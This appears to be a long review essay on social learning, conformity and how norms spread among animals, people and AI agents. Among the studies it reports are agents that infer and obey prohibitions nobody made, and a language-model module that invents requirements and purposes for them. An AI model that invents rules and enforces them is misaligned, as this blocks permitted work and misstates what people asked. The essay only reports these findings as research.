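The vervets' two colours and the wild tits' two sides were equally good, so those animals had no difference in rewards to learn from. In *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017) gave a group of 25 white-faced capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica a harder task, opening Panamá fruits, which have nutritious seeds inside a tough husk lined with stinging hairs. The trees are almost absent from this group's territory, but up to five adults had grown up elsewhere and probably knew how to open the fruit.

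Over 75 days the team recorded seven techniques on 1,441 fruits and noted which monkeys were watching each time. Twenty-one monkeys opened at least one fruit. The most common technique, splitting the seam with the canine teeth, worked 89% of the time and took 71 seconds on average. Chewing a hole took about five and a half minutes.

Barrett and colleagues then compared statistical models of how each monkey combined its own results with what others had recently done. The monkeys tended to copy older animals and quick, successful techniques. They showed no sign of conformity, and rare techniques attracted slightly more attention than common ones. This is better evidence about whom animals copy than the vervet males provide, because the researchers knew what each monkey could have seen, but it comes from a single group.

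Vervets also copy the more successful technique when some techniques work better than others. Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021), in *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, gave two wild groups peanuts in their shells. In the group that took to eating them, biting the side of the shell worked on 47% of attempts, and the two other techniques each worked on fewer than 10%. The success of a technique and the rank of the monkeys using it influenced the monkeys' choices most. Following the majority explained their choices less well than either. Copying high-ranking animals might also explain the males who switched colours of maize.

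A large field experiment did find conformity, but mainly in young birds. Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, offered cockatoos in Sydney almonds with shells dyed red or blue. They trained four birds at two roosts, and 349 birds across five roosts learned to eat the almonds within ten days of first exposure. At one roost without trained birds, no bird touched the almonds for three days. On the fourth day, a young female arrived who had watched other birds eat them 130 times elsewhere. She started eating, and 15 more birds joined in before the session ended.

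Penndorf and colleagues measured conformity in colour choice by estimating an exponent like the α in the restaurant model. It was about 1.7 for young females and 2.0 for young males, but 1.1 and 0.9 for adults. With an exponent of 2, a colour that makes up 60% of the observed choices attracts 69% of copiers. The estimates are uncertain, and the model couldn't account for the birds' general preference for red. Penndorf and colleagues expect this to mostly affect a different estimate, but a shared preference is one of the conditions that Acerbi and colleagues warn about.

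### Pineapple farmers and Fijian villagers

In the 1990s many farmers in southern Ghana began growing pineapples without knowing how much fertiliser was best. Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, asked farmers whom they talked to about farming and tracked what they planted. Neighbours share soil and weather, so farmers who change their methods at the same time may just be reacting to the same conditions. Conley and Udry therefore looked at harvests that earned more or less than a farmer would have expected.

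Pineapple farmers adjusted their fertiliser use towards that of contacts who had done surprisingly well. They were also more likely to change how much they used when contacts using similar amounts had done surprisingly badly. Newcomers to the crop responded most, and farmers gave more weight to experienced growers. There was no sign of such learning for maize and cassava, which the farmers already knew how to grow. Roughly as the models predict, people copied what was profitable, mainly when they were uncertain.

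Pineapple farmers can compare profits after a harvest, but success at many other skills is harder to measure. Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the Nature of Cultural Transmission Networks*, asked Fijian villagers aged ten and over whom they would learn from about fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. The villagers favoured people they thought successful or knowledgeable, and people who lived nearby. Success in one area also counted in others. For example, Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, say that people might choose great fishermen as models for growing yams. The villagers' answers show whom they look up to, which isn't quite the same as whom they copy.

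Fiji also has a real counterpart to the newcomer's reef fish. In *The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied taboos on the seafood that pregnant and breastfeeding women may eat. The taboos target the most toxic species, including reef fish that can carry ciguatera, a poison that people can't see, smell or taste. Henrich and Henrich estimate that the taboos cut a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Women learn them partly from their families and partly from locally respected people.

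Copying makes sense here because trial and error is dangerous, and one harmless fish is little evidence that the next is safe. But some of the taboos have no apparent benefit, and a woman who copies them all can't easily tell which ones protect her. The study shows that copying can maintain a useful rule, but not how people arrived at it, because nobody observed that process.

### Copying too little

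In laboratories, by contrast, people often copy less than they should. In *Social Information Use and Social Information Waste*, Morin and colleagues (2021) reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which adults gave too little weight to information from others, and four in which they gave it too much.

In a typical task, someone guesses a quantity, sees another person's guess and can then revise their own. If both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best revision is the average of the two guesses, which halves the expected squared error. People usually stay closer to their own guess. Someone who moves only 30% of the way towards the other guess has an expected squared error of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of the original, compared with 0.5 for averaging, so this mistake adds fairly little error.

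Copying too little does more harm when one person has found something much better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Human Social Learning Strategies* (2011), Mesoudi had people design virtual arrowheads for a hunting game. Copying successful players worked well, but participants did it less than they should have.

The field studies don't contradict this. Conley and Udry show that farmers learned from their contacts, but not that they learned as much as would have benefited them. The setting probably matters too. A bad guess in a laboratory does little harm, while a bad choice of fertiliser can spoil a crop. Villagers can also choose advisers whose record they know.

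The averages also hide large differences between people. Molleman and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent Individual Differences in Human Social Learning Strategies*, found that some people mainly look at what the majority does and others at what brings good results, and that each person tends to do the same across tasks. Age also made a difference among Barrett's capuchins, where younger monkeys were more influenced than older ones both by others and by their own results.

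How much people copy also varies between societies. In an artefact-design task, Mesoudi and colleagues (2015) found that people in mainland China copied more than British people did, while people in Hong Kong and Chinese immigrants in Britain copied about as much as the British. *Subsistence Styles Shape Human Social Learning Strategies* (Glowacki and Molleman, 2017) compared three populations of one ethnic group. Herders and town dwellers, who depend heavily on each other, copied much more than independent small-scale farmers, who relied mostly on their own payoffs. Such large differences between closely related groups suggest that people partly learn how much to copy. An experiment on students in one country is therefore a poor guide to people in general.

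### How well the predictions hold up

The prediction with the best support is that animals copy more when exploring is risky, though much of the evidence comes from captive animals. *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information* describes guppies that learned which of two feeders held food and then watched other guppies eat at the wrong one. They ignored what they had seen if using their own feeder carried no extra risk. They followed the others if using it meant swimming behind a barrier and losing sight of the shoal, which exposes a guppy to predators. Rats may be an exception. They relied less on other rats' food choices when cats were nearby, although the danger was mostly in crossing open ground, not in trying the food.

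The evidence also supports the prediction that learners copy when uncertain, at least when they have no relevant experience, like the vervet infants and the new pineapple farmers. Kendal and colleagues knew of no test of a narrower version of the prediction, in which an animal knows several behaviours but isn't sure which one suits its surroundings. Chimento's study of birds in unfamiliar foliage comes fairly close to such a test.

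These studies show payoff-biased copying when results are quick and visible, as with an opened fruit, or at least measurable, as with a harvest. They provide much less evidence about copying when benefits are hard to trace to a behaviour.

The evidence for conformist copying is weaker, even in people. Acerbi and colleagues note that the convincing human experiments tell participants instantly, without any effort on their part, how many others chose each option. Attempts to find the same bias in everyday life have mostly failed. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* (2026) calls the animal evidence mixed. For example, wild vervets that moved to new groups adopted those groups' diets, but captive chimpanzees that moved did not.

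Some evidence suggests that animals adjust when the environment changes. In Aplin, Sheldon and McElreath's *Conformity does not perpetuate suboptimal traditions in a wild population of songbirds* (2017), the rewards from a puzzle box suddenly changed, and great tits adapted mainly through their own experience, as critical learners would. But none of these field studies varied the rate of change enough to test the thresholds in Rogers's model.

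His central claim, that copying can spread without making a population better off, is even harder to test, because that requires measuring survival or reproduction. In *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity*, Bolcato and Aplin (2025) find only two animal traditions that have a nearly proven link with fitness. In one, bottlenose dolphins in Western Australia learn from their mothers to use sponges as tools to find fish on the seabed. During a marine heatwave, these tool users survived at a higher rate than other dolphins.

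There are also few field tests of copying when a norm is enforced. The animals in these experiments could choose either colour or either side of a door without being punished, and Conley and Udry studied a choice about profit rather than approval. Of these cases, only the Fijian taboos are rules about what a person ought to do.

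## How does a learner tell an enforced rule from a habit?

Suppose the newcomer to the fishing village notices in her first week that nobody eats the reef fish and that every fisherman taps the side of his boat before setting out. She can't tell from watching people comply whether the villagers would scold her for ignoring both customs, only one, or neither.

A newcomer who can't tell rules from habits has some reason to copy both, because breaking a rule can do her more harm than copying a needless habit. If she taps her boat for no reason, she loses a second, but if she eats a forbidden fish, she may lose her neighbours' goodwill.

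### Children and useless steps

Children often copy the useless steps in a demonstration along with the necessary ones. *'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, traces the research on this to a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten, in which an adult used both kinds of steps to get a treat out of a puzzle box. When the box was opaque, both young chimpanzees and children aged three and four tended to copy the useless steps, which is reasonable if you can't see how a box works. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps, but the children still copied them.

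According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, later studies found over-imitation in adults and across cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that it appears between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how common over-imitation is. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child may copy everything to show that she was paying attention, and that nothing bad happens if she wastes time. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, so it isn't purely a product of the laboratory.

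One explanation is that children misunderstand how the box works. Evans et al. (2018) describe the theory that people automatically copy whatever a demonstrator does, which helps them learn skills whose workings are hidden but sometimes leads them to copy unnecessary actions. *Social Learning in the Real-World* leans towards explanations of this kind, because its participants copied without any social interaction to prompt them.

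*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* counts against this explanation. The study used familiar objects, so there was little for a child to misunderstand, yet 62% of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once. Children who had copied an action later rated it as sillier than the other children did.

Another explanation is that children think the useless step is a rule. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which a puppet takes a turn after the child. If the puppet skips the step, children often criticise the puppet without being asked. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* quotes a typical protest from a three-year-old: "No, it does not go like this!" A child who cared only about the treat would have little reason to object to a shorter way of getting it.

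Children are also selective about what they copy. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult operates a device with her head. Infants of 14 months tend not to copy this if her hands were full, which would explain why she used her head. In 2016 Keupp and others found that preschoolers copy fewer useless actions when copying means a material loss. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) later used this result as a standard for judging AI agents.

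Both explanations can be partly right. A child might copy a strange step because she thinks it could be necessary or expected, or because she likes the adult. But the puppet experiments are good evidence that children sometimes infer a rule from a single demonstration, without seeing anyone punished.

### Did people evolve to learn norms?

Some researchers, including Chudek and Henrich, think that children infer rules so readily because humans evolved to do so. Chudek and Henrich define norms as "learned behavioral standards shared and enforced by a community". They hold that people inherit a "norm psychology", a set of mental mechanisms specialised for norms, but that children still have to learn which norms their group has. On their account, groups with norms rewarded people who were good at learning and following them, so natural selection favoured genes for these abilities.

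As Heyes recounts in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Sripada and Stich set out the most detailed version in 2006. In their model, one mechanism notices signs of a norm and works out what it requires. Another stores the rule and motivates people to follow it and to punish those who don't. They rely on four observations:

- Every known society has norms.
- Norms govern things that affect survival and reproduction, such as food and sex.
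- Children follow and enforce norms early, without needing to be taught.
- People obey norms when they have nothing to gain, for example by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again.

Heyes accepts most of this but doubts that it shows a specialised, inherited mechanism. Societies that face similar problems could have arrived at norms independently, using general intelligence. A skill can also be important in many societies without an evolved mechanism behind it, as with reading, which is too recent for people to have evolved one. Early learning would be evidence of something innate only if children knew more than their surroundings could have taught them, and adults constantly reveal their attitudes in casual remarks. As for selfless enforcement, people in laboratory games pay to punish strangers who cheated someone else, but outside the laboratory they seldom do so when nobody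 is watching. The players may therefore partly be trying to please the experimenter.

Heyes points to evidence that people confuse habits with rules. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, with explanations such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate a questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable if they thought it was common. People even disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species. She argues that a mechanism built specifically for enforced rules shouldn't confuse them so often with behaviour that is merely common.

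Believers in an evolved norm psychology could reply that mistaking a habit for a rule is useful, since the mistake usually does the learner little harm. Heyes calls this a fudge unless someone specifies when such errors would have been beneficial and shows that people make them in those conditions. The reply seems more plausible than she allows, because many of the errors do so little harm. But it doesn't favour an innate mechanism, because a general-purpose learner would have the same reason to be cautious.

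Heyes also cites brain studies in which people rated faces or music and then learned what others thought. Agreeing with others activated the reward system that responds to food and money. This suggests that ordinary reward learning helps people pick up norms. However, the studies were about matching other people's tastes, and an evolved norm psychology could use the same reward system.

She proposes that people inherit general learning abilities, which they share with other animals, and that interacting with others during childhood builds their ability to reason about norms. She says that nobody has systematically tested the two theories against each other. Both theories can explain over-imitation, so it doesn't show which is right.

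### Learning from punishment

Experiments with artificial agents can show how far a learner gets without any mechanism built for norms, though they can't show what people inherit. The agents in Köster and colleagues' berry game had no such mechanism, but they learned to avoid the slow-acting poisonous berry once others punished eating it. They learned this better when a harmless berry was also taboo.

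Köster and colleagues call a taboo like the one on the harmless berry a "silly rule". Early in training, agents committed more offences when two berries were forbidden than when only one was, but their offences later fell faster and to a lower level.

The silly rule also kept punishment accurate. Some populations that had only the useful rule later went back to punishing innocent agents, while populations with both rules didn't. Punishing an innocent agent lowered the group's total score by 55 points, compared with 20 for punishing an offender. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act, although the pattern was uneven.

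Hadfield-Menell and others had earlier suggested that silly rules help people judge whether a group still enforces its rules. Someone who sees neighbours object to the wrong hat can guess that they would also object to theft, without waiting for a theft to happen.

People may be unable to tell which of their own rules are silly. Köster and colleagues give the example of groups in Latin America that add ash when they cook maize. The cooks generally explain it as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal.

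The berry game made one part of the problem easy, however. The program marked every offender, so no agent had to work out what counted as an offence. (Learning from punishment has other weaknesses too: it can teach a learner to hide what it does, and it can keep a harmful custom going.)

### Predicting what the group will punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that had to learn what the group disapproved of. Nothing in the game was forbidden in advance. Each agent could zap others nearby and had a classifier, a neural network that used an observation of another agent to estimate the probability *p* that the group would punish that agent.

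The classifiers learned from every encounter in the group, as if news of each one spread by gossip. A zap counted as disapproval, and not zapping when another agent was in range counted as approval. For each encounter, training reduced the error

−*z* log *p* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*),

where *z* is 1 if there was a zap and 0 if there wasn't. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the classifier put the probability of a zap at 90%, the error is about 0.1 when there was a zap and 2.3 when there wasn't.

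Agents received a small bonus for zapping when their classifier estimated at least a 50% probability of disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the estimate was lower. So the agents learned the content of the norms, but Vinitsky and colleagues had built in the motivation to enforce them.

In one game, the agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. Agents with classifiers agreed on a colour more often than agents without them, and earned more even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which the classifiers learned chance patterns in the early punishments and the agents then reinforced those patterns. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

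Learning from sanctions becomes harder once everyone obeys, because there is little left to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after the early part of training. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then quickly fell. They aren't sure why, but the classifiers may have forgotten how the group treated offences that no longer happened. A newcomer to a village where nobody has eaten the fish for twenty years would have the same trouble, since she would never see anyone scolded for it.

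Sanctions can also be hard to interpret. The agents sometimes zapped rivals just to get to the food first, and the classifiers counted this as disapproval too. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw did worse than agents that learned from all sanctions, though still better than agents with no classifier.

### Learning rules by watching

A learner can infer a rule without waiting for punishment by noticing what others give up. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* describes agents that assume everyone else is pursuing their own interests while following a shared set of rules. If others keep walking past apples they want, they may be following a rule against eating them.

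The agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a rule exists by how much more likely each observation is if the rule exists than if it doesn't. Suppose a learner starts with a 5% belief that there is a rule against picking apples on a neighbour's land. It expects others to leave such apples alone 95% of the time if the rule exists and 50% if it doesn't. Each apple left alone then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five such observations the probability is about 57%, and after ten, 97%.

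In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules. The experienced agents followed five of them, and no agent punished anyone. By the end, the learner was confident of most of the five rules, whereas agents that learn norms from reward and punishment need millions of steps.

But it also came to believe in many rules that didn't exist. On average, it was at least 95% sure of 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it was that sure of were real. When the others followed just one rule, only 6% of those rules were real. In one case, the learner decided that agents weren't allowed to move when more than 55% of the river was dirty. In fact, the river rarely got that dirty because other agents kept cleaning it.

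The learner made this kind of mistake because it could explain what others did only by self-interest or rules. If people always leave apples alone because the apples are sour, a learner that thinks they are sweet will infer a rule. The learner could also miss a real rule that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners but had to chase them to do it and often failed, so the learner was only about 40% sure that this rule existed.

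Inferring a rule that doesn't exist does little harm when the rule is easy to follow. The mistake matters more for a learner that obeys every rule it infers, as these agents did, because each imagined prohibition stops it from doing something that nobody had forbidden.

### Language models in an unfamiliar community

Language models are trained on text about many human norms, so they may follow one without having learned it from the people around them. To rule this out, Wynn and colleagues tested them on 48 arbitrary rules that their training text was unlikely to contain. Some rules required messages to include a smiley face or to have fewer than 30 words. Others required made-up words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "plok" in place of "therefore".

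Two copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, discussed difficult multiple-choice questions while following one of these rules. A newcomer, Google's small Gemma-3 4B, wasn't given the rule. When its message followed the rule, the others shared their answers and reasoning with it. Otherwise they replied only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer went from mostly watching to mostly taking part. Seeing the others' reasoning improved its answers considerably, which made the rule worth learning.

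Given only a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the rule and got fewer than 30% of the questions right. Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, also mostly failed to follow the rules in this setup.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. The simplest module edited the message to resemble past conversations. The others first wrote a guess at the rule, in some cases by comparing the community's messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.

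These modules helped a lot, but unevenly. Messages followed the rule 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, and about 35% of the time with two smaller models. Rules that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase were followed most often, at 61%, while rules that required using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17% of the time. When the rule was to begin messages with "gramblix", one model did so 62% of the time, but when the required word was "zorbax", it did so only 2% of the time. The two rules are equally simple, so the model was probably responding more to how natural a pattern was for it to write than to what the community enforced.

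The comparison with memory alone isn't entirely fair. The newcomer's instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, with no mention of a hidden rule, whereas the instructions for most of the modules did mention one. Part of the improvement may have come from telling the model that there was a rule to find.

Wynn and colleagues next gave the community members quirks, such as a favourite symbol, that nobody enforced. The agents copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The module identified this rule but also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements for every message. It gave made-up purposes for them, such as using stars to mark secondary points. In another case, the rule was to include a star, but the module named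 only "velmish".

The simplest module unsurprisingly copied quirks, because its instructions were to match the patterns in earlier conversations. But modules designed to take refusals into account also copied them, although somewhat less.

Finally, Wynn and colleagues made copying quirks a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Children in a similar position drop some of the useless actions, but the agents got worse at answering correctly and following the rules. Even with Gemma 4 31B, the best editor, both measures fell by more than half.

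Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents imitated indiscriminately and kept doing so when it hurt them. That is the most likely explanation, though a tight word limit could also have lowered scores, for instance by leaving less room for reasoning.

The study also tested only a single newcomer, a community with settled rules and one set of questions, as Wynn and colleagues acknowledge. Their list of limits omits the newcomer model's small size, which may matter more. They argue that the problem isn't just a lack of scale, and the results partly support them, since the larger editing model was much better at following rules but still copied quirks. But most of the models were small, so the study is weak evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

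The agents could have found the real rule by leaving out one feature at a time. Suppose an agent had been including a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" in every message. If it had sent four messages, each missing a different feature, three would still have received a proper reply. Only the one without the lightning bolt would have been refused, which would have shown that the lightning bolt was required. An agent that always includes all four is never refused, so it never learns which one matters. Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that try to work out whether the group would have refused a message without a particular feature. Testing a rule in a debate risks one unanswered message, but someone who eats a fish to test whether a village forbids it could face much worse consequences, because the neighbours will remember.

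## Does the way of learning change which norm a group reaches?

Which norm a group reaches can depend on how its members learn, even if nothing else about their situation differs. The clearest demonstration is an economic model of firms deciding how much to produce. The firms don't punish each other, so the output levels they settle on aren't norms in the full sense, but a norm could easily form around them.

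### Four firms in one market

Suppose four firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 100 minus their total output.

A firm makes a best reply if it chooses the output that would earn it the most if the others repeated their last output. If the other three make *S* units between them, a firm that makes *q* units earns *q*(100 − *S* − *q*), which is highest when *q* = (100 − *S*)/2. When every firm makes 20 units, *S* is 60 and the best reply is again 20, so no firm has a reason to change. The price is then 20 and each firm earns 400.

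Suppose the firms instead copy whichever firm earned the most last time. They start at 20 units each, and one of them makes 22 by mistake. The price falls to 18. That firm earns 396, less than before, but the others earn only 360, so they copy it. Once all four make 22 units, each earns 264. Every firm sells at the same price, so whoever produces most earns most as long as the price is above zero. Further increases made by mistake spread the same way, until each firm makes 25 units and nobody earns anything.

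One firm can't reverse this by cutting its output. If the other three each make 25 units, the fourth firm's most profitable output is 12.5, which raises the price to 12.5 and its profit from zero to 156. But the others now earn 312 each, so firms that copy the top earner don't copy the cut.

| How the firms decide | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to maximise their joint profit | 12.5 | 50 | 625 |
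| Make best replies | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Copy the most profitable firm | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a general version of the copying result in 1997. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Evolving Rules* that copying favours any change that improves a firm's position relative to its rivals, even if it makes every firm poorer. Their version includes production costs, which also discourage firms from overshooting. In the example without costs, a firm that went past 25 would earn nothing, like every other firm.

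When people play such games in the laboratory, experimenters often find both best replies and copying, in proportions that depend on what information the players get, according to Ding and colleagues. That makes sense, since a player who sees only rivals' outputs and profits can copy them but can't calculate a best reply. One experiment found the same person using both rules, and people switch rules during long experiments.

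Ding and colleagues therefore built a model in which firms can also switch rules. They found that best replies can survive, even though copiers earn more than best repliers in the same market. Another economist had conjectured from this advantage that copying would take over. If four copiers have earned nothing for years and one switches to best replies by mistake, it earns 156 in its first round while the other three earn 312 each. But the copiers' average over the years is still close to zero, so best replies appear to be the better rule and the others may adopt it. In the long run, the market can end up with four best repliers producing 20 units each or four copiers producing 25 each. If mistakes about rules are as common as mistakes about output, copiers can also settle at many other levels.

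### Copying in public-goods games

Public-goods games create a similar problem for people. Suppose four players have 20 points each and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 points for each point they contribute. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32 points, and if nobody contributes anything, each keeps 20. But if three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 44 points and the others with 24. Whoever gives least earns most, so people who copy the top earner will learn to free-ride.

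In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) sorted people by whether they tended to look at what the majority did or at what had brought others success, then placed each type in separate groups. When the groups played a social dilemma, the 16 majority-oriented groups cooperated considerably more than the eight success-oriented groups. The majority-oriented groups also tended to earn more, according to the University of Nottingham's *Focusing on the success of others can make us selfish* (2015).

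Information about successful people doesn't always have this effect. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, let 346 people spend up to 10 points to raise or lower a partner's score by three times as much. Most participants first read that either the majority or the highest earner had raised, lowered or not changed a partner's score. People who read about spite were less generous than people who read about altruism, but it made no difference whether the example came from the majority or the top earner. The researchers had invented these examples, so the top earner was as likely to be generous as spiteful. In a public-goods game, by contrast, the top earner is usually a free rider. This suggests that copying successful people makes a group selfish mainly when those people succeeded by being selfish.

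People can also learn to free-ride without copying anyone. In repeated public-goods games, contributions often start high and then fall. Players could be learning from their own earnings that giving doesn't pay, or generous players could be retaliating against stingy ones, as many researchers concluded. Most experiments make it hard to tell which, because they show players both what others gave and what they themselves earned. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in a study of 616 participants and concluded that learning from one's own earnings matters more.

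*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned to give less even when their partners were computers choosing at random, which retaliation can't easily explain. They also learned to give less when each contributed point returned 0.8 of a point, so keeping it gained them only 0.2. A meta-analysis of 237 public-goods games, cited in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, found that people stop cooperating sooner when it is easier to learn that free-riding earns more.

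*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a large experiment that does not fit this account. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. The experiment found no evidence that people copied their best-performing neighbour, and between 25% and 45% of players almost always made the same choice whatever happened around them.

Cooperation outside the laboratory may also decline for other reasons. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. They took loans in groups, and every member lost access to future credit if the group didn't repay in full. Cooperation declined over the long run, and the researchers attribute much of this to departures from rational behaviour that varied over time, rather than to people learning which choices benefited them.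 However, unlike free riders in a public-goods game, these borrowers had a lot to lose if they let their group fail.

### Does conformity explain large-scale cooperation?

If copying successful individuals undermines cooperation, people must have some other way of sustaining it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, proposed that conformity helps sustain cooperation. Smith (2020) reviews the debate in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*.

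In Boyd and Richerson's example, people migrate between a religious group, whose members help each other even when it leaves them worse off, and a group in which nobody helps. If migrants and children adopt whatever most people around them do, the two groups stay different, even though free riders do better than helpers within the religious group. The religious group can then outcompete the other.

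A simple calculation shows how conformity could do this. Suppose that in each generation people conform when they copy, with an exponent of 2 in the earlier restaurant formula, and that 5% of those who would have helped then stop because they do better by free-riding. A group that starts with 90% helpers settles at about 95%, while a group that starts with 10% loses nearly all of them within two generations. If people copied at random instead, both groups would lose 5% of their helpers every generation until none were left.

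The objection is that natural selection should work against such conformists, because someone who followed the majority about hunting and cooking but not about helping would enjoy everyone else's help without helping in return. Boyd and Richerson answer that conformity usually serves people well, and that the drawbacks of a more selective rule might outweigh its benefits.

Smith doubts this, because even sticklebacks and great tits adjust how they learn to suit the circumstances. People who can learn from others in economic games tend to copy high earners, and there is little evidence that they learn to cooperate by conforming. Smith doesn't count the majority-oriented players in van den Berg's experiment as conformists, since their choices depended on payoffs and group members didn't become more alike.

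So naive conformity probably doesn't explain large-scale cooperation, but competition between cultural groups might. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) still hold that the standard approaches in evolutionary biology and psychology can't fully explain why humans are as social as they are. Smith points out that many newer versions of the theory rely on punishment, which can stabilise any norm, helpful or not, and gives people a selfish reason to cooperate.

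People could also copy successful groups. Suppose one group in the public-goods game above has three full contributors and a free rider, while another has one full contributor and three free riders. The average player earns 29 points in the first group and 23 in the second. Copying the best individual means copying the free rider who earned 44 points, whereas a person who copies the typical member of the better group will contribute. *When groups attract* (2026) cites theoretical work in which copying based purely on group success favours cooperation more than the other kinds of success-based copying studied. However, copying successful groups requires people to know how other groups are doing, which is harder than watching a neighbour.

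### Selection among language model strategies

Researchers have also let strategies written by language models compete, and passed the successful ones to new agents. In an early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, a donor could give up some of its points, and its partner received twice as many. Agents never met the same partner again, but each donor could see what its partner had recently given, and what that partner's earlier partners had given. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

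Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, groups of GPT-4o agents became less generous, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Success-based copying could favour generosity here because donors could withhold points from agents who had given little. Even so, cooperation rose sharply in only three of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents in those runs gave an average of 50% to 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold for first-generation giving.

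The averages are also hard to interpret because new agents rewrote the survivors' strategies, and Claude may have tended to make them more generous regardless of which ones had survived. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule this out.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with this by adding a condition without selection. They had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 work on hard arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for each token, or small piece of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable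 agents. In the condition without selection, they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round and rewrote the prompts of other randomly chosen agents for the replacements.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
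| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise without selection wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone could account for about half of the improvement in the first market. In the second market, selection clearly caused accuracy to collapse, even though rewriting seemed to push it up. Agents that showed their working paid for every word and went bankrupt, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. Nobody had told the agents how the market paid or how they were doing, so they weren't trying to game it. The experiment doesn't involve cooperation, but it shows that copying successful agents can ruin a trait that has no price in the market.

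In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users in social dilemmas. Each user chose one of three small models and told it to be selfish or collective-minded. The models wrote strategies, first in English and then as computer code. After playing, each user compared results with another user picked at random. The better the other user had done, the more likely the first was to copy that user's model and instruction. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

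The table gives the final results, with welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible group outcome to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
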